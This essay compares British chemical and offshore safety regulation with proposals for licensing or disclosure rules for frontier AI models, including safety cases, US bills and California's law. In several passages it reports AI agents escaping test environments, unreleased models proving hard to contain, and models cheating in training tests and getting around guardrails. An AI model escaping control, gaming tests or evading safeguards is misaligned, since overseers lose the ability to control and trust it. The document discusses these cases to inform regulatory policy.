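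The Regulations also count substances that are not on the site if it is reasonably foreseeable that a process could generate them when it goes out of control. Without that rule, a plant like the one at Seveso could truthfully report that it held almost no dioxin. An AI law could similarly cover dangerous abilities that a developer should have foreseen, even if it never meant to train them.

### The thresholds

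COMAH applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location under one operator's control. An operator has to count the largest quantity of each substance that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. It compares that figure with two thresholds in the schedule to the 2015 Regulations. Below the lower figure, COMAH normally does not apply. At or above it, the site is in the lower tier, and at or above the higher figure it is in the upper tier. Some examples, in tonnes:

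| Substance | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Ethanol, stored cold | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Ethanol, kept above its boiling point | 10 | 50 |

The schedule lists 48 substances or groups of substances by name, and the rest fall into general categories such as "flammable liquids". Ethanol belongs to one of these categories, and its threshold in tonnes depends on how the operator keeps it. A leak of cold ethanol forms a pool, which can burn. If ethanol leaked while held under pressure above its boiling point, much of it would flash into vapour and could form an explosive cloud like the one at Flixborough. The lower-tier threshold is therefore 500 times smaller for the hot liquid than for the cold.

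About 950 sites in Great Britain come under COMAH, according to *COMAH Regulations Explained* on the safety website HSE Blog, which credits the figure to the regulator. Britain has well over a million employers, so almost all of them fall outside the regime. COMAH also excludes some dangerous sites and activities that other laws cover, including sites under Ministry of Defence control, radiation hazards, offshore oil and gas, and most transport of chemicals by road and rail.

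### Adding substances together

A site could hold ten dangerous substances, each just under its threshold, and be more dangerous than a site that holds one substance just over. The schedule deals with this through an aggregation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the quantity of a substance on site and Q is the threshold for that substance. A site is in the upper tier if the total is 1 or more using the upper-tier thresholds, and in the lower tier if it is 1 or more using only the lower-tier thresholds.

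Suppose a works holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia. Neither reaches its own lower-tier threshold.

| | Chlorine (6 t) | Ammonia (30 t) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 6/10 = 0.60 | 30/50 = 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Upper tier | 6/25 = 0.24 | 30/200 = 0.15 | 0.39 |

The lower-tier total is above 1 and the upper-tier total is well below 1, so the works is a lower-tier site, although neither gas alone would have made it one.

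Operators have to do this sum three times, for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. A substance counts only in the sums that match its properties. Chlorine and ammonia are both poisonous to breathe, so both count towards the health total. If the works instead held 12 tonnes of bromine (threshold 20) and 30 tonnes of LPG, the fractions would again both be 0.6, but bromine is toxic and LPG is flammable, so they would never be added together and the works would be outside COMAH. This rule is a simplification, since an LPG fire could burst a bromine tank. The general duties would still require the operator to guard against that.

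When calculating whether a site reaches a COMAH threshold, the operator must ignore a substance if the site holds no more than 2% of the threshold quantity and the substance is kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2% of the lower-tier threshold is 200 kg.

Any threshold gives operators a reason to stay just below it. If the works in the example cut its chlorine to 3.9 tonnes, its total would fall to 0.99 and it would leave the regime. When HSE consulted on the 2015 Regulations, one operator said that it might manage its stock to remain in the lower tier. Cutting stock does reduce the hazard, because a site with less chlorine can release less. More frequent deliveries may partly offset that reduction, because each one involves connecting and disconnecting a hose and puts another lorry on roads where COMAH does not apply. Even so, tonnage is a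 more direct measure of hazard than computing power, which some AI laws use as their threshold.

A site can also change tier without any change in the chemicals it holds. Most of the categories depend on each chemical's official classification, so when new evidence shows that a substance is more toxic than people thought, the sites that hold it may cross a threshold. Their operators then have a year to notify the regulator and two years to produce a safety report, and the sites can keep operating in the meantime.

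Reclassification can be slow. *The Chemicals (Health and Safety) (Amendment, Consequential and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* rewrote the procedure for official classifications. On the ordinary route, HSE has 12 months to publish a technical report, 6 to publish an opinion and 12 to make a recommendation. The minister then has 3 months to decide, making 33 months in total, or 39 in exceptional cases. Proposals from places with similar systems, including the EU, can take a faster route, and suppliers' own classifications can change sooner. The delay is tolerable for chemicals because their toxicity doesn't change in the meantime, but it would be a serious weakness in a list of dangerous AI capabilities. The AI minister said the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete was doubling every five months. If that trend held, the length would grow almost a hundredfold in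 33 months.

### What each tier owes

| Duty | Below threshold | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duties under the 1974 Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take, and demonstrate, all measures necessary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the regulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Major accident prevention policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supply basic information for the public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety report | No | No | Yes |
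| Internal and external emergency plans | No | No | Yes |
| Send safety information to neighbours | No | No | Yes |

Under regulation 5, every COMAH operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm to people and the environment if one happens. For risks to people, HSE in practice applies the ALARP test rather than treating this duty as absolute. COMAH adds a duty on operators to show the regulator that they have taken these measures, and an inspector can ask them to do so on any visit.

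The operator's notification to the regulator covers who runs the site, what substances are there, in what quantity and form, what the operator does with them, and what nearby could cause an accident or make one worse. HSE's *COMAH Notifications* says operators of new sites must send it before construction and update it before operation, usually three to four months ahead. They must also notify the regulator before significantly changing quantities or processes.

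A major accident prevention policy is a written statement of the operator's aims and its managers' responsibilities. It can be fairly short, but the operator must implement it through a safety management system that covers areas such as training, maintenance and operating procedures. A lower-tier operator keeps the policy on file and must review it at least every five years, but does not have to submit it for examination.

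Regulators rely on inspection to find out whether lower-tier sites are safe. HSE's *Public information on establishments subject to COMAH 2015* explains that they draw up an inspection plan for every COMAH site each year and set priorities according to the substances, the activity and the surroundings. By law, they cannot wait for an operator's paperwork before they inspect. They must tell the operator their conclusions and what it must do within four months of an inspection, and they must return within six months if they find an important breach.

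The upper-tier safety report must identify the possible major accidents and demonstrate that the operator has taken the necessary measures against them. It must also demonstrate that the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance are safe and reliable enough. Operators must review the report every five years, and sooner after a major accident, when new knowledge justifies it, or before a change that would significantly affect major hazards. Unlike an offshore safety case, the report must also give the authorities enough information to write an emergency plan and to decide what people may build nearby.

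Upper-tier sites need two emergency plans. The operator writes an internal one for the site, after consulting its workers, the emergency services and others. The local authority writes an external one for the surrounding area, normally within six months of receiving the operator's information. Each must test its plan at least every three years. If the safety report shows that no major accident could have effects outside the site, the regulator can excuse the local authority from writing the external plan.

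Basic facts about every COMAH site are available online, including its main hazards in simple terms, how people would learn of an accident, and the date of the last routine inspection. Operators of upper-tier sites must also send clear instructions to everyone likely to be in the danger area, including schools and hospitals, without waiting to be asked, and repeat this at least every five years. At Seveso, families went on living under the path of the cloud for two weeks because nobody had given them such instructions.

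With 30 tonnes of ammonia, the chlorine and ammonia works could raise its chlorine to 21 tonnes and stay in the lower tier, since 0.84 + 0.15 = 0.99. One more tonne of chlorine would bring the total to 1.03, and the works would legally count as a new upper-tier site. Its operator could not bring in the extra chlorine until it had sent the regulator a safety report and received the regulator's conclusions.

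### Conclusions instead of acceptance

The operator of a completely new upper-tier site must send a safety report and receive the regulator's conclusions before it starts building. Before it starts operating the site, it must send any new information and again wait for the regulator's conclusions. The regulator must reply within a "reasonable period" but has no fixed deadline, and its silence does not count as permission.

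As in the offshore regime, the operator must wait for the regulator, but here the regulator gives its conclusions without deciding to accept or refuse. Once the operator has the conclusions, it may go ahead unless the regulator has prohibited operation. The regulator must do so if the measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient", and may do so if the operator has failed to send a required report on time.

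A site can fall short of "all measures necessary" without being seriously deficient. The operator is then breaking the law, and inspectors can serve an improvement notice with a deadline, but the plant can normally run while the operator fixes the problem. A new offshore platform with a comparable weakness could be unable to start operating because its safety case has not been accepted. The difference is greatest when the evidence is inconclusive, for example when an operator wants to use an unfamiliar process and assessors cannot tell whether its safeguards are good enough. Offshore, they can refuse the case because they are not persuaded. Under COMAH, they would have to decide whether uncertainty alone amounts to a serious deficiency, which is harder to defend if the operator appeals to an employment tribunal. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is similarly inconclusive, so a law copied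 from COMAH could allow models that a law copied from the offshore regime would block.

COMAH is also looser about changes than the offshore rules, under which a material change has to wait for acceptance. An operator whose upper-tier plant was already running before June 2015 must submit a revised safety report before making a significant modification, but it generally does not have to wait for a reply if the site stays in the same tier. COMAH also does not require an independent verifier to check safety-critical equipment, or make it a separate offence to depart from the safety report. An operator that abandoned a precaution described in its report could still be prosecuted for failing to take all measures necessary, which carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine.

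The offshore rules began with Lord Cullen's inquiry, and COMAH began with European directives. HSE's *FAQs by Regulation* explains that government policy was to implement directives by "copy out" where appropriate, following their wording closely. Anyone choosing between the two regimes as a model for AI therefore can't assume that these differences reflect a considered judgement by Parliament that chemical works need less control than oil platforms.

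### Permission to use the site

COMAH grants no licence, but planning law controls where major hazard sites can be located. It does this mainly through hazardous substances consent, according to a memorandum between ONR and its partner regulators. It is a crime to keep a listed substance, such as chlorine, at or above a "controlled quantity" without this consent, which usually comes from the local council. The council consults HSE and the environmental regulator, and may refuse consent or attach conditions.

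Hazardous substances consent and COMAH have separate lists. A site needs consent to hold 2 tonnes or more of hydrogen, but COMAH applies only from 5 tonnes, so a site with 3 tonnes needs the council's permission but has no COMAH duties. The council decides only whether the site is an acceptable place for the substance, given who lives and works nearby, and leaves the running of the plant to the safety regulators.

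Consent also affects what can be built nearby. HSE draws zones around the site and advises the council on proposals to build inside them, and it is more likely to object to a school than to a warehouse. The council can reject the advice, though HSE can ask ministers to take over the decision. The zones make sense because heat, blast and toxic gas weaken with distance. Although consent is the only part of the system that requires approval, it has no obvious use for AI, because the damage from a misused model would not centre on the building that housed it.

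### Two regulators and their bills

The COMAH regulator, called "the competent authority", is HSE, or ONR at nuclear sites, acting jointly with the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales. According to the Environment Agency's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, HSE or ONR normally leads on dangers to people and the Agency on dangers to the environment. A tank of pesticide can threaten both a town and a river, and neither body has all the expertise needed to assess both dangers.

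The regulators charge operators by the hour for this work. HSE (2026) raised its COMAH rate from £212 to £218 on 1 April, and its offshore rate from £322 to £332. The Environment Agency (2025) listed a rate of £264 for its own COMAH work. In a hypothetical case where examining a safety report took 200 hours of HSE's time and 100 of the Agency's, the operator would owe HSE £43,600 and the Agency £26,400, or £70,000 in all.

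The fee may not exceed the costs the regulators reasonably incurred, and each invoice must state the work done. Most upper-tier operators also pay for HSE's enforcement of ordinary health and safety law on their sites, and local authorities can charge them for writing and testing the external emergency plan. The regulators cannot bill operators for prosecuting them once a case reaches court. Because it charges by the hour, a regulator can take on more sites without asking the Treasury for more money, provided it can find the specialists, since a vacant post brings in no fees.

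## The case for requiring permission for the most capable models

Offshore and chemical operators have to explain why their plants are safe enough before anything goes wrong. Some researchers, politicians and AI executives want the companies that build frontier models to do the same. They argue that a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, and that a lawsuit or prosecution afterwards would come too late. They add that the developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.

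Some of the people calling for stricter rules work for the companies concerned. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which discusses how to manage the most capable models' risks to public safety, had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, outlined an American law with risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI advances. Established companies may like rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but that does not make the argument for permission wrong.

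### What liability and fixed rules leave out

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No company could pay for that. Suppose a developer worth £50 billion has a 1% chance of causing £500 billion of harm, and could remove the risk by spending £1 billion. The expected harm is £5 billion, so the Edwards test would plainly require the precaution. But a court can take no more than the company has, so the company's expected loss is only £500 million, half the cost of the precaution. The threat of being sued would not be enough to make it spend the money.

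Amodei wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calling liability vital but saying the incentives don't align. Voluntary promises have a different weakness. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's view that even if most frontier companies operate safely, one that doesn't is enough to put the public at risk.

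A regulator could instead write detailed rules, such as a list of tests that every model must pass. Buhl and colleagues argue that the regulator knows less than the developer about how to make a model safe, and that some of what the developer's staff know is hard to pass on even if they want to. They also warn that the rules may be out of date before anyone can amend them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise describes political institutions as slow to act.

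A safety case avoids some of this because the developer chooses the argument. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues sketched a case based on inability, meaning that the model was too weak to cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. They expected developers of more dangerous models to argue that their safeguards worked, or that the model would not use its abilities to do harm. Two years later, agents had broken out of a test environment and reached real systems. A duty to present a convincing case would have required the developer to find a new argument without any need to change the law, whereas a regulator that had written the inability tests into law would have had to replace them.

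The duty to convince also means that doubt about a model's safety counts against the developer. Buhl and colleagues explain that in a safety case regime, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Under an ordinary rule, a regulator that wants to stop a company usually has to establish that it broke the rule, so doubt favours the company, even when the company could have done the research to resolve it.

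Safety cases are more flexible than fixed rules, but Buhl and colleagues concede that fixed rules are clearer for developers and easier for outsiders to scrutinise. A safety case can be long, technical and partly secret, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is good enough. They conclude that neither approach is better in general and list conditions that favour safety cases. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, since there are only a handful of developers and those developers can afford the work. But one condition is that the activity is highly dangerous, and they rate this as only "possible" because experts disagree about it. The incidents of 2026 have made that rating look cautious, though a model escaping from a test is far less serious than a model killing thousands of people.

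Neither the onshore nor the offshore British regime for petrochemical sites grants a safety licence, and only the offshore one requires the regulator to accept a safety case. Buhl and colleagues, who cite both as a precedent, therefore oversimplify when they write that a regulator in such industries must approve a safety case before granting a licence. Supporters who cite the British precedent need to say whether they want to copy the onshore or the offshore regime.

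### Before training, internal use or release

A permissioning regime also has to specify when a developer must ask for permission. Release is the easiest moment to define. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, one of three frontier AI bills now in the US Congress, would require approval at that point.

By then a model may have been running inside the company for months. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Unreleased models were also behind the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills's sources are anonymous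 and some want training to stop, so they may be describing the worst of what they have seen. But Anthropic itself told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

People at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If the rule required permission only for release, a company that did this would never need permission, however dangerous the model. The rule could encourage this, since a company whose application looked likely to fail could keep the model and use it for research.

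Permission before training would catch everything, but at that stage the regulator would have no model to examine. The developer could only predict what the model would be able to do. It could, however, show how it would protect the model from theft, what it would test during training, and which results would make it stop. Companies already make some decisions on this basis. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, Stanton reports. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.)

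Training has dangers of its own. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. Mills reports that more capable models get better at cheating in these tests, including by getting around safety guardrails. A regulator that ignored training would miss this behaviour until the model was finished.

If permission were required before internal use, the regulator could examine a real model. But the developer has to run the model to gather evidence about it, so the law could allow tests in an isolated environment and require permission before the model had access to real systems or helped to build its successor. Some of the agents in the summer incidents escaped from that kind of isolation, so the tests need some control too.

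| Point | What the regulator could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, test plans, rules for stopping | Nobody has measured the model's abilities |
| Before internal use | The trained model, its safeguards and its test results | The developer must run the model to produce the evidence |
| Before release | All of that, plus experience inside the company | Harm may already have happened |

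An AI regime could combine the three by borrowing from the offshore regulations. Before training, a developer could send the regulator a notification like the one for a platform's design, which the regulator can comment on but cannot reject. Risky tests could follow the rule for drilling a well, where the operator gives notice and cannot start if the regulator objects. The developer would need an accepted safety case before using the model internally. It would need a revised case before release, because a model that is safe with a few hundred trained employees may not be safe with millions of strangers.

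The wait for permission would probably be the most contested part. According to Stanton, Anthropic waits 14 days after training before letting a new model do research aimed at improving later ones. An offshore assessment takes about 90 or 180 days, depending on the installation. If the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow by about half in 90 days and more than double in 180. A company held back for that long could fall well behind a foreign rival that wasn't. Supporters of a slower pace would welcome some of that delay. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks has time to catch up.

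### A British law, part by part

A British law built from the existing regulations might look like this:

| Part | Rule for frontier AI | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | The company that trains the model | Both regimes |
| Trigger | Two tiers; only the upper one needs permission | COMAH |
| Content of the case | Hazards, likelihood, safeguards, management | Mainly offshore |
| Acceptance | The developer waits until the regulator accepts | Offshore |
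| Keeping to the case | Departing from an accepted case is a crime | Offshore |
| Independent checks | Outsiders examine the critical safeguards | Offshore |
| Material change | A change to the basis of acceptance needs new acceptance | Offshore |
| Emergency plans | The developer and the authorities prepare for an escape or theft | COMAH |
| Notices | Inspectors can order improvements or stop the activity | 1974 Act and COMAH |
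| Appeal | A tribunal reviews the inspectors' notices | 1974 Act |

Buhl and colleagues use "frontier AI developer" to mean an organisation that designs and trains complete systems, and exclude those that build products on top of them. A bank that bought access to a model for its call centre would therefore not have to write a safety case. If a company retrained another developer's model so heavily that it gained new abilities, it would make sense for that company to become the duty holder for the new version. Otherwise the original developer would be responsible for work it had never seen.

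Lower-tier developers would notify the regulator, keep a written policy on preventing major accidents, and accept inspections. Upper-tier developers would do all this and also need permission. The original FRONTIER Act, proposed in July 2026 by a group that included two Republicans and a Democrat, also had tiers but based them on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). COMAH bases its tiers on the hazard, which is fairer to a large company with a harmless model, but applying this to AI would require a measure equivalent to tonnes of a dangerous substance.

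*From Principles to Rules* (2024) mentions two duties that would fit in a safety case, risk assessments and safety and security measures. Buhl and colleagues divide the safety case into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch, the scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, with an AI assistant that watches for misuse and alerts staff. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. If twenty models each just met that limit, the combined chance would be about one in 500,000 a year.

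Nobody could check such a figure against experience, just as Nypro could not have learned the risk at Flixborough from its accident record. The developer would have to reason from what the model can do and how its safeguards might fail. Most of the leading companies already have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Buhl and colleagues say that the developer must show that it has followed its own framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

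Supporters of permission have good reason to prefer the offshore rule on accepting safety cases to COMAH's, because the offshore rule lets the regulator refuse a case when the evidence is inconclusive. Buhl and colleagues also describe a gentler start, in which developers would submit safety cases but the regulator could not refuse them. The regulator would gain experience and could receive stronger powers later if the evidence of serious risk grew. That seems sensible for a regulator new to such cases, but until it received those powers, Britain would be relying on the developers' goodwill.

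Developers would be legally required to follow their own safety cases. If a developer wrote that a second model would monitor every action its agents took, and then switched the monitor off to save money, it would commit an offence even if no accident followed. Many of the companies' current safety commitments are voluntary, and this requirement would make the most important ones enforceable without the regulator having to write them.

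**Independent checks.** The AI equivalents of an offshore platform's shutdown valves might be the filters that block dangerous requests, the systems that monitor agents, and the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Each would have a performance standard, such as the share of known attacks it must stop. HSE found that offshore verifiers often checked only that the operator had done its own tests, so AI evaluators would need enough access to inspect the safeguards directly. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in the companies with "roughly employee-like access".

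The government could employ the evaluators or license private firms. A discussion of American proposals, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A private evaluator with only five possible clients would be under strong pressure to keep each one. In the offshore regime, the duty holder also selects the verifier, but the problem is milder because there are far more platforms than AI labs.

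A developer could not wait three months for approval of every update. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues therefore covers a year of expected improvement from better prompts and better software around the model, plus further training up to about 10% of the original computation. Their hypothetical model took 10²⁶ calculations to train, so the limit on further training would be about 10²⁵. Updates within these limits would need no approval, but the developer would have to write a new safety case before going beyond them.

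A margin based on computation would miss some important changes that require no training, such as giving a model access to a company's payment system or switching off a filter. The law would therefore also need the offshore test, which is whether a change alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the case.

A rule modelled on COMAH's could require a developer to agree an emergency plan with the government in advance, setting out who would cut off an escaped agent, who would warn the companies it might attack, and how quickly they would act. The plan would need testing far more often than every three years, the interval COMAH requires.

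Inspectors could use improvement and prohibition notices much as they do now. A rule modelled on COMAH would also require the regulator to prohibit any activity whose safety measures were seriously deficient. Under the 1974 Act, an employer can appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal. The appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise. A prohibition on a dangerous model should also stay in force during an appeal, but an employment tribunal would be ill-suited to judging whether a model can deceive its monitors. A developer should also be able to challenge a refusal to accept its safety case. Amodei wants any power to block models to follow a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary and secretive decisions.

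Ordinary AI would need no permission. A warehouse that uses AI to direct its forklifts already owes its workers the general duties of the 1974 Act, and existing regulators would continue to supervise AI where people use it, as the government prefers. Parliament could also adopt the Commons committee's suggestion of a duty on developers to prevent harm. A draft US Senate bill in September 2026 had two similar layers, a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This division is one of the attractions of the British approach for people who worry that regulation will stifle small companies, because most small companies would never have to write a safety case.

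### Amodei's plan and the American bills

The most detailed current proposals are American. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes five principles for a federal law. Under one, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Under another, government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The other three are embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. The speed limit, he suggests, could include a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build the next.

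Under this plan the government could block training, internal use or release if a model presented an unacceptable risk. It could therefore act earlier than under a rule that covered only release. The burden of proof looks closer to COMAH's than to the offshore regime's, because officials would have to decide that the risk was unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, a developer might be free to go ahead.

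According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three bills in Congress would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act is closest to offshore acceptance. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under the revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan now leads. That bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

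Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The bill, still a discussion draft, would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and keep humans in charge of AI research. Its sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican. One of them, Celeste Maloy, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

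On permission, however, the SAFE AI Act may be weaker than MONITOR. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But the Act may not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. A British bill could combine MONITOR's approval requirement with the SAFE AI Act's attention to internal use.

All of these plans depend on enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new frontier model. Under MONITOR, a shortage of reviewers could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. If a developer may proceed unless somebody objects, the same shortage would let dangerous models through.

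The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. That is quick for safety law; Britain gave existing oil platforms up to two and a half years to get their safety cases accepted. But the platforms changed little in that time, whereas the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete would grow about twelvefold in 18 months at the present rate.

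## The case for disclosure and existing law instead

Many people who take the risks of frontier AI seriously don't want developers to need a regulator's permission. Some think the law should regulate how people use models but not how developers build them. Others would require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, but not to wait for approval. Both groups fear that licensing would shut out small companies and give officials a power they could use for political ends. The American government gave them some evidence for the fear of political misuse in the summer of 2026.

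### Regulating uses

The British government made the case for relying on existing regulators in a white paper in March 2023. It proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation. Bodies such as HSE and the Financial Conduct Authority would apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in the fields they already supervised. Labour ministers have largely kept this approach for most AI systems. A medicines regulator knows more than a new AI agency would about the safety of a tool for reading scans, and it already has powers to act. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a single "super-regulator" for AI could duplicate or conflict with the work of existing agencies.

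The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is dangerous. A request to find flaws in software, for example, could come from its owner or from a thief, and a model that can't tell which must either refuse the owner or risk helping the thief. They would put the defences where attackers use the output. For example, email scanners and blacklists of web addresses stop phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords) whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

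This argument is convincing for phishing, because the scanners exist and work fairly well, but nobody has a scanner that stops a new pathogen. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Rules on use also do little when there is no user. No customer was involved when agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, so a law on how customers use AI would not have applied.

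Existing British law covers some of the risks from frontier AI. An AI developer with staff in London is an employer, so section 3 of the 1974 Act already requires it to protect the public from risks to health and safety that its work creates. That duty could cover an escaped agent that shut down a hospital's computers, though probably not one that only emptied bank accounts. But, as at Flixborough, the duty would not require the developer to tell an inspector anything beforehand.

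### Small companies and open models

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that licensing could not contain dangerous models for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. If the cost of frontier models fell at that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in seven years. Many more groups could then afford to train one, and the malicious ones would not apply for a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that monitoring every large data centre would take draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They concluded that licensing would buy a few years at most.

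A few years might be worth having if people used them to repair vulnerable software or prepare for epidemics. The international problem is harder for one country to solve. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but much harder to apply traditional regulation to frontier development worldwide. A British permissioning regime could control a model's release in Britain, but could not by itself stop anyone from training it elsewhere.

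Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licensing to leave the industry in the hands of a few large companies. A security flaw in one model would then affect thousands of products built on it, and the licensed companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. This prediction is hard to reconcile with their first argument, that licensing can't be enforced, because an unenforceable rule would not keep rivals out. Both arguments could still be partly true if small law-abiding companies gave up and criminals carried on without licences.

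David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's November plan on similar grounds. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks wrote that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models. In his view, the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

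Suppose it costs £5 million to write a safety case and pay for its assessment. That is 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but 25% for one that earns £20 million. The second company is very unlikely to be training a frontier model, so Sacks's objection is weak against a rule that covers only frontier models, as Amodei intends the plan to do. It is strong against a rule that also covers small models. The objection would get stronger if training costs kept falling, because smaller companies would reach any fixed level of capability each year. The regulator would then have to require safety cases from those companies too, or stop checking models it once thought dangerous enough to check.

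Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers cannot watch for misuse or recall the copies. Since a safety case could not rely on monitoring, developers would have to show that the model was safe even after strangers had removed its safeguards, and the most capable open models might well fail. Opponents of licensing think this would protect companies that keep their models closed. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tighter control could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and draw money away from improving computer security. Supporters can reply that a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall.

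Large companies can also have reasons to favour light rules. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing several states' disclosure laws into federal law and preventing states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. One national disclosure law would be cheaper for OpenAI than a different law in each state, and much cheaper than waiting for permission. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is good for the public.

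### Disclosure laws in California and New York

An approval system works best when the regulator knows what evidence to ask for. A medicines regulator can ask for a trial that compares patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, find that a simplistic version of this approach would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and some of the risks involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody knows enough to assign them probabilities. Stanford HAI adds that regulators cannot easily turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test. It prefers incident reports and outside audits with government oversight, which would let officials learn about the risks without a drastic increase in staff.

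Supporters of disclosure want to collect that evidence before deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's law as a way to learn enough for future regulation without freezing the technology. Britain did something similar with chemicals, where the duty to notify came before the duty to write safety reports. But even the duty to notify came eight years after Flixborough, which is a very long time in AI.

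California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must all publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the model's intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These developers' model reports must also summarise their risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them.

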